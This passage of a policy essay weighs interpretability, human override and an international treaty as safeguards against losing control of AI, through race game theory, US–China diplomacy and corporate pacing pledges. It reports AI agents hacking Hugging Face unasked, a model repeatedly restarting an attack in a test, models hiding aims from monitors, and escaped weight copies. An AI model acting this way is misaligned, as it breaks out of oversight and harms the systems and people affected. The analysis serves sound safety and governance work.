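
| Dangerous race | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| A races | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too. If B races, A still prefers to race, because falling behind wouldn't protect it from B's system. Each country wants to do what the other does, so it matters how well they can check on each other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it is more than one-third sure that B is doing so. If the chance of losing control were 12 per cent, A would need to be about 71 per cent sure. Below 10 per cent, the dangerous race becomes the winnable one again, and inspection alone could not make restraint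 the better choice.

Real governments have no agreed figures to work from, and people who see the danger differently in effect face different incentives. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That month Donald Trump, the US president, said of warnings about AI taking over that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

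Similarly, a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its competitors, and is still exposed to whatever they build.

### What Washington and Beijing have refused

Trump's public position closely fits the winnable race. On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump played down the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but also that people had to be careful with it, VOA reports.

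China's foreign ministry answered Amodei by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called his essay a Cold War playbook. But Amodei had asked for both a global slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, so the reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown without those limits. In comments to the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to computing power.

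There is some evidence that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously. Mint reports that the country's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to watch for progress that exceeds people's ability to control it. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said China and the US had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. But the Chinese government also treats AI as a source of economic growth and national power, and senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not argued for slowing down.

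### What governments and companies have agreed

Four agreements and appeals from the autumn of 2026 bear on loss of control. None of them limits how fast anyone develops AI.

| | Does it bind? | What it limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call for an oversight institution, 21 September | No | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | No enforcement terms announced | Nothing | Nobody |
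| White House accord with companies, 29 September | "Morally", in Trump's word, but not in law | How companies monitor their models, not what they build | Each company's own auditor and board |
| US–China understanding on military decisions, November | Unwritten | Major military action without human involvement | Nobody |

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and the president of Finland started the leaders' call. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed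 institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. But Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. Most of the countries that signed do little frontier AI development, so they gave up little by signing. They still have some power, because makers of advanced chips depend on ASML, a company based in the Netherlands, which signed. The Dutch government could in principle make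 refusing to join a treaty expensive.

Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The channel is still useful because it would give a government somebody to call if an escaped system were running on computers in the other country.

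No written statement after the talks included the November understanding, so it rests on the word of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human. The second version is much narrower, since it would leave out smaller decisions that could add up to a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the understanding but told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what a machine recommends. A human would then be involved, as the understanding requires, but would not really be deciding. The understanding also does not cover incidents like those of summer 2026,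 which began in tests run by companies and a government institute.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and an external auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

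The companies committed to working with an auditor, but the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing.

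The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If staff can take a warning to directors who don't run the product, executives will find it harder to ignore. But the directors answer to shareholders, and the accord doesn't require them to tell the public or the government.

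The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves open the option of turning the commitments into law later.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which he saw a group of agents that was badly misaligned but not yet very capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

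He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when people first called for one, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show that behaviour, so he thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, similar to the access some bank supervisors have. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some coordination between them is legally difficult. The United States and other democracies would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China, while taking seriously how hard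 such agreements are to verify.

The dangerous race helps explain why the evaluators come first. A company willing to slow down if its competitors do needs to know what they are doing. Anthropic had earlier promised to slow down only if every rival did the same, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, the critical essay by Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge that never has to be kept. That is probably true when nobody can check what the other companies are doing, but with evaluators in each of them, a conditional promise might take effect.

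Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without people), and pacing in general. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the risk assessments would cover models used only inside companies, which matters because the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that US states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

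Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects more to Amodei's role than to his worries. He agrees that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep everyone in roughly their present order. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but a weak reason to think the danger is exaggerated. Amodei partly agrees, saying that nobody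 should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has acted without waiting for a law. It postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and held back one model from full internal use. The Straits Times reports that the company meanwhile moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

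Tech Trenches replies that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original November date and will have only its word for when training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when it is ready. It kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Tech Trenches also gives one piece of evidence in Anthropic's favour. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. But the prospectus doesn't show that the delay was long enough, or that the company wouldn't have needed some of that time anyway.

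Outside evaluators could establish the dates fairly easily if they had access to training schedules and records of how the company's chips were used. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. Outsiders would still have to trust METR, but it has much less to gain than Anthropic from a favourable assessment.

It is unclear whether delays like these can last. According to Scripps News, Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Amodei has called the delays costly, and shareholders may become less patient if a competitor catches up. A law that applied to every company would remove much of that pressure, at least within one country.

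### Sanctions

A treaty needs a way to deter cheating. In the winnable race, a country that cheats while the other holds back gets 5 points instead of 3, so the expected penalty must exceed 2 points. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty itself must exceed 4 points. If they catch only a tenth, it must exceed 20. Weaker verification therefore requires harsher punishment, which governments are less likely to carry out.

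*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, the earlier version of Scher and colleagues' proposal, makes cheating easier to establish because inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended. It defines any unauthorised work beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The most obvious sanction is to withhold advanced chips, but the United States already does this to China without a treaty, so threatening to do it would deter very little. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to supply some in return for compliance and be ready to stop. Instead, on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. Bessent, quoted by The Straits Times, said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy while it builds up its own industry, which he thinks is probably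 many years behind. If China's industry catches up, the sanction will lose most of its force.

Sanctions also take months or years to hurt, and a government that expected its secret project to give it a decisive advantage might reasonably decide to put up with them until the project succeeded.

### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed sabotage as a faster threat. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a state will not let a rival try to dominate the world with AI, because it would be harmed whether the rival succeeded or lost control of the system. It could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. If every major power knows this, each has little reason to try for dominance.

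They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation between the leading powers. To make that situation more stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would bring which response, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The idea's main attraction when both governments refuse to slow down is that it doesn't need a treaty or a rival's consent.

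The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. In the winnable race, a country whose rival is racing gets 1 point if it races too and 3 if it restores mutual restraint through sabotage. If it would lose 100 points in a war, even an attack that is certain to work makes sense only if the chance of war is below 2 per cent. In the dangerous race, restoring restraint is worth 6 points, so the country could accept a risk of up to 6 per cent. A threat of sabotage is therefore most believable from a government that fears what its rival is building.

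Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack that everybody would recognise, and a state retaliates only after it happens. To stop a rival's AI project, however, a state has to attack first, relying on intelligence about progress that is gradual and hard to see. It may wait until the rival has already copied the model's weights, or act too early and attack a harmless project. If it attacks only as a warning, the rival may not be able to tell this from the start of a larger war.

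If a developer lost control of an AI agent and it broke into another country's computers without instructions, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the break-in could look like deliberate sabotage by the developer's government. The US–China incident channel might be most valuable in this situation, provided each side believed what the other told it.

### Whether China would sign and cheat

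Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign a treaty and cheat, and there are reasons to believe this beyond a general distrust of China. A large secret project would be likely to leak in the United States, where companies face journalists, courts, shareholders and members of Congress, but it might not leak under the Chinese state. American restrictions have also been hard to enforce, as chip smuggling shows. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their outputs. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

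Those accusations show that some Chinese companies get round American rules, which isn't the same as China breaking a treaty it helped to write. More importantly, a treaty worth signing wouldn't depend on trust. Its value would depend on whether inspectors would notice a dangerous project in time, and whether the United States would be worse off than it is now if they didn't. Without a treaty, China can train whatever its chips allow, openly and at full speed. Under a treaty, a secret project would be limited to hidden chips and fewer people, and would risk exposure at every stage.

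That comparison leaves out what the United States would have given up by slowing down. If it held back and a Chinese project continued, China could take the lead, which Amodei thinks would be gravely dangerous. But Amodei also argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the lead is even larger. On this view, the United States could resume development after discovering a violation, so cheating would set it back but not necessarily make it lose the race. How long it could slow down without losing its lead is disputed. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese models are, by some measures, just as capable as American ones.

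Chinese officials might likewise suspect that a treaty was meant to preserve an American lead, since the United States tightened chip controls within days of agreeing to an understanding on military AI. The draft treaty's inspections would apply to both countries, and only a mutual arrangement of this kind is likely to satisfy either.

The case for a treaty is weakest on hidden sites, because inspectors might miss one large enough to train a frontier model. Until inspectors can find such sites, American officials would have to rely partly on Chinese leaders believing that an uncontrolled system would harm China too. A government that believed this would expect to gain less from cheating, so inspections could deter it even if they missed more sites.

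## The three safeguards put to the same failures

A treaty might prevent a secret training run but be useless against a model that has already escaped, so a fair comparison has to test all three safeguards against the same failures. Four cases cover most of the ways people might lose control. A model in a laboratory may have a hidden aim, a copy of a dangerous model may be running where its developer can't reach it, a rival state may have a secret project, or people may gradually come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

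### A hidden aim in the laboratory

Interpretability is most likely to work here, because the developer has the weights and can record every activation. The developer's researchers, and any outside evaluators it has let in, need to finish examining the model before the company starts using it internally. Finishing by the public release may be too late, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

In the 14 days Anthropic has promised to wait, a researcher who works eight hours a day and spends two hours on each attribution graph could study 56 prompts. If only a quarter gave satisfying insight, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 14 graphs would be useful. Inspection at this speed has to rely mostly on probes and automated tools that researchers have already tested on models with known flaws, and someone needs the authority to hold the model back.

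Override is also strongest in this case, because every copy runs on machines the developer controls and staff can stop them within minutes of deciding to.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous aim and will act on it. An inspection that catches half of such aims reduces the risk to 5 per cent. An override with five steps, each 90 per cent reliable, works 59 per cent of the time and reduces the risk further, to about 2 per cent. But a model that can hide its aim from inspectors may also be able to hide its actions from monitors, in which case the risk would stay closer to 5 per cent.

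A treaty would do less, because its inspectors would mostly measure how much computation a training run used, and they could not learn the resulting model's aims from that. The treaty would help if it banned training runs of that size or also required independent testing.

### A copy beyond the developer's reach

The largest openly available models occupy about one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about 13 minutes. The British institute took up to an hour to halt its agents, and Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to withdraw Fable 5, so a developer that reacted at either speed would probably be too late to stop the first copy from leaving. Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second would lengthen the transfer to about 22 hours. Such a limit is easy to set, but it has to be in place beforehand.

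Once a copy has escaped, cloud companies, network operators and governments would have to find and disconnect it, ideally within hours. Companies that rent out specialised chips are the obvious place to start. They would need legal power to cut off a customer at short notice, and governments would need to know whom to contact in other countries. The search would be much harder if the system had spread across a botnet, as Amodei fears.

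Nobody can attach a probe to the escaped copy, but the developer still has the same weights and could study them to learn what the system is likely to do next, including whether it would obey a genuine request to stop. This analysis could take days, so it is more useful for planning than for the first response.

A treaty already in force could help with the search, because a register of chips would narrow down where a large system could be running. It would help less in finding a single copy running on one of the small groups of chips that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. Governments could not negotiate a treaty in the time available after an escape.

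### A rival state's secret project

The rival's developers might use interpretability and override, since they don't want to lose control either, but no other government could inspect the model or switch it off. Outsiders could only try to cut off the supply of chips, which works slowly, or sabotage the project, which could start a war.

A treaty is therefore the main safeguard, and one country's restraint is a poor substitute. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

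Inspectors and intelligence agencies might have to work faster than that. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Running at half speed, the largest could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days, and the smallest in under eight months. Finding a site in that time would be very difficult unless governments had already spent years tracking chips. They would also need to have already agreed how to respond, because sanctions could easily take longer to hurt than the training run to finish.

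### Dependence that nobody can afford to end

Bengio and colleagues call this case passive loss of control. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief warned that people should not accept "a handover of society to AI", according to Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026).

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who delegate decisions to AI may still keep control through effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Loss of control becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to regain it. A regulator could check for these means of control directly, for example by asking a hospital who can overrule its AI system and what would replace it tomorrow.

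In this case, an off switch can become useless even if it still works. Suppose that switching off a widely used model costs $100 million today and would prevent $10 billion of damage if an alarm is real. Operators should switch it off if the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. If growing dependence on the model doubles the cost every year, they would need to be 32 per cent sure after five years. After seven years, switching it off would cost $12.8 billion, more than the damage prevented, so they should leave it running even if they were certain the alarm was real.

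Regulators and the institutions that use AI must act. They have years to do it, but the work gets more expensive the longer they wait. They need backups, staff who can still do the job, and regular practice at working without the main model.

Interpretability adds little, because the models may be doing exactly what their users asked. It could still reveal a flaw that might make many institutions fail at once because they use the same model. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so dependence on AI could keep growing while the treaty was in force.

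### The four cases compared

| Case | Interpretability | Override | Treaty | Who must act, and how fast | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim in a laboratory | Best chance of finding it, but may miss it | Strong once somebody raises an alarm | Helps if it forbids the training run or requires testing | Developer and evaluators; days to inspect, minutes to stop | Tested detectors, authority to delay or stop |
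| Copy beyond the developer's reach | Can study the developer's own copy | Weaker the further the system spreads | Narrows the search if already in force | Cloud companies, network operators and governments; hours | Limits on outgoing data, power to disconnect customers, contacts abroad |
| Rival's secret project | Only if the rival uses it | None, short of sabotage | Main safeguard, but weak against hidden sites | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and leaders; weeks to months | Chip tracking, agreed penalties |
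| Gradual dependence | Little, except for shared flaws | Works, but may cost too much to use | Little, unless it also covers how people use AI | Regulators and institutions; years | Backups, trained staff, practice shutdowns |

### What each safeguard needs from the others

Operators need a reason to stop a system, so override depends on detection. Probes can raise some of the alarms, although most of these will be false if bad actions are rare. An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, so detection depends just as much on override.

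Without a way to stop chips, a treaty would have to rely on sanctions. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run can order the operator to cut the power, but only at a site that lets them in. Chips that need a renewable licence would stop once it expired, even if the operator refused to cooperate.

Interpretability research mainly needs time, which a treaty might provide. Amodei wants to use a slowdown partly for interpretability and more thorough testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The draft treaty would still let researchers run and study existing models, which would give them plenty to work on.

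Ending the treaty would also require interpretability, or something equally good. Scher and colleagues want to halt development until people can build superintelligence safely. Without a reliable way to check a model's aims, governments would have to guess when that point had come or keep the halt in place indefinitely.

A treaty is also likely to take the longest to put in place. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, concludes that AI companies must therefore act first, by adopting common testing protocols and paying for an independent research body. He admits that this plan has little chance of success. The White House accord is only a small step towards it.

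### When safeguards fail together

If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together in only 0.1 per cent of cases. Now suppose that a shared cause disables all three 5 per cent of the time, and that they otherwise fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051

That is about 5.1 per cent, or 51 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so improving the individual safeguards hardly helps. If one of them failed independently only 1 per cent of the time, the total would still be about 5.0 per cent. Halving the shared cause would reduce it to 2.6 per cent.

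Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven techniques for making models behave as intended would fail for the same reasons. They compared the techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability. Three of the cheapest techniques share nearly all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training method. Altering a model's internal representations, their example of interpretability, has different weaknesses, so they think it is worth including even though it can fail. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, such as Thornley's design for agents that don't resist shutdown.

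Their analysis is exploratory and doesn't cover override or treaties, but some causes could conceivably disable all three safeguards. Fear of falling behind could lead a company to rush its inspections and ignore alarms, and its government to refuse a treaty. Rapid progress could make detectors, human overseers and limits on computation obsolete at about the same time. If people used one AI model to interpret other models, monitor agents and check treaty declarations, a flaw in that model could affect all three jobs.

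The 0.1 per cent figure is also too hopeful because it assumes that any one of the safeguards could stop the failure alone. Only the treaty has much chance of stopping a rival's secret project, so its failure rate can't be multiplied by those of the other two.

### Which safeguard should come first

Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, thinks only an international ban on superintelligence will be enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments not to wait for another warning. He argues in the online magazine Persuasion that no technical solution is in sight, and cites Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. Miotti adds that even if one scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it.

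This last point is his best, because one careful developer can't protect people from a careless one. He is less convincing on enforcement. He says satellites can easily track the data centres, which is true of the biggest but not of the smaller sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten. He also wants to ban superintelligence without restricting other AI, but a ban would have to limit something measurable, such as computation, and would probably block some harmless systems too.

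In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects pacing, writing that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Amodei expects far more from an extra year or two, though he doesn't promise that it would be enough. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call to slow down, and that OpenAI had paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, a very small part of the time Amodei wants. Euronews reports that by December Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for limits on superintelligent AI, so how much pacing differs from a ban may depend on where those limits are set.

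Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, thinks both camps exaggerate the danger. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling the recent incidents "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did what people had asked them to do and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He worries more that large companies will shape regulation to keep out smaller competitors, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, thinks the alarm is itself harmful and calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*.

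LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented much of the trouble. If weak security were the whole problem, developers should put security and working overrides first, and a treaty would be unnecessary. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, pursuing the goal they were given by means their developers hadn't intended. Much of what safety researchers worry about is behavior of this kind. Preventable accidents can also keep happening if companies are in too much of a hurry to prevent them.

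Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take rapid progress seriously but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than AI improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences centred on societal resilience, with alignment as only one part. RAND (2026) similarly recommends making resilience (the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover) the central goal of AI policy.

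AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures, such as AI non-proliferation. Resilience is the best answer to gradual dependence, and it lowers the cost of using any override. In the example of the widely used model, keeping the cost of switching it off at $100 million would keep the confidence needed to do so at 1 per cent. Resilience would do much less to stop a rival's project, and there may be catastrophes from which no society could recover.

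### The facts in dispute

Miotti and Amodei disagree mostly about how long the safety research will take. If the research needs three more years and dangerous systems are two years away, an 18-month slowdown is enough. If it needs 20 years, the same slowdown only postpones the problem. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, but Anthropic's 2027 target for interpretability will provide some evidence, and the case for a ban would be stronger if Anthropic missed it by a wide margin.

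The dispute with LeCun is easier to test. If bad sandboxes fully explained the incidents, different models would behave about equally badly in the same sandbox. In the replays of the British test, Mythos 5 began the attack again far more often than three other models, so the model matters as well as the sandbox. That doesn't show that the problem will grow as models become more capable.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Amodei about how close AI is to automating its own development. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents, while Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. Both can be true, because much of a company's research consists of tasks with checkable results, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI performs on those tasks and on open-ended work. How close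 AI is to automating its own development affects how much time people have for any of the safeguards.

They also expect slow-moving organisations to limit how quickly AI changes society. That is plausible for hospitals and law firms. But an escaped system wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to either.

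Whether a ban could work depends partly on how many chips governments can find. Miotti points to the small number of companies that make advanced chips, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep capable models scarce. Miotti also expects monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible within a few years, as algorithms and chips improve.

Better evidence would not settle every disagreement. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and want to stop. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. He still opposes a ban, partly because he expects AI to bring benefits such as cures for most major diseases.
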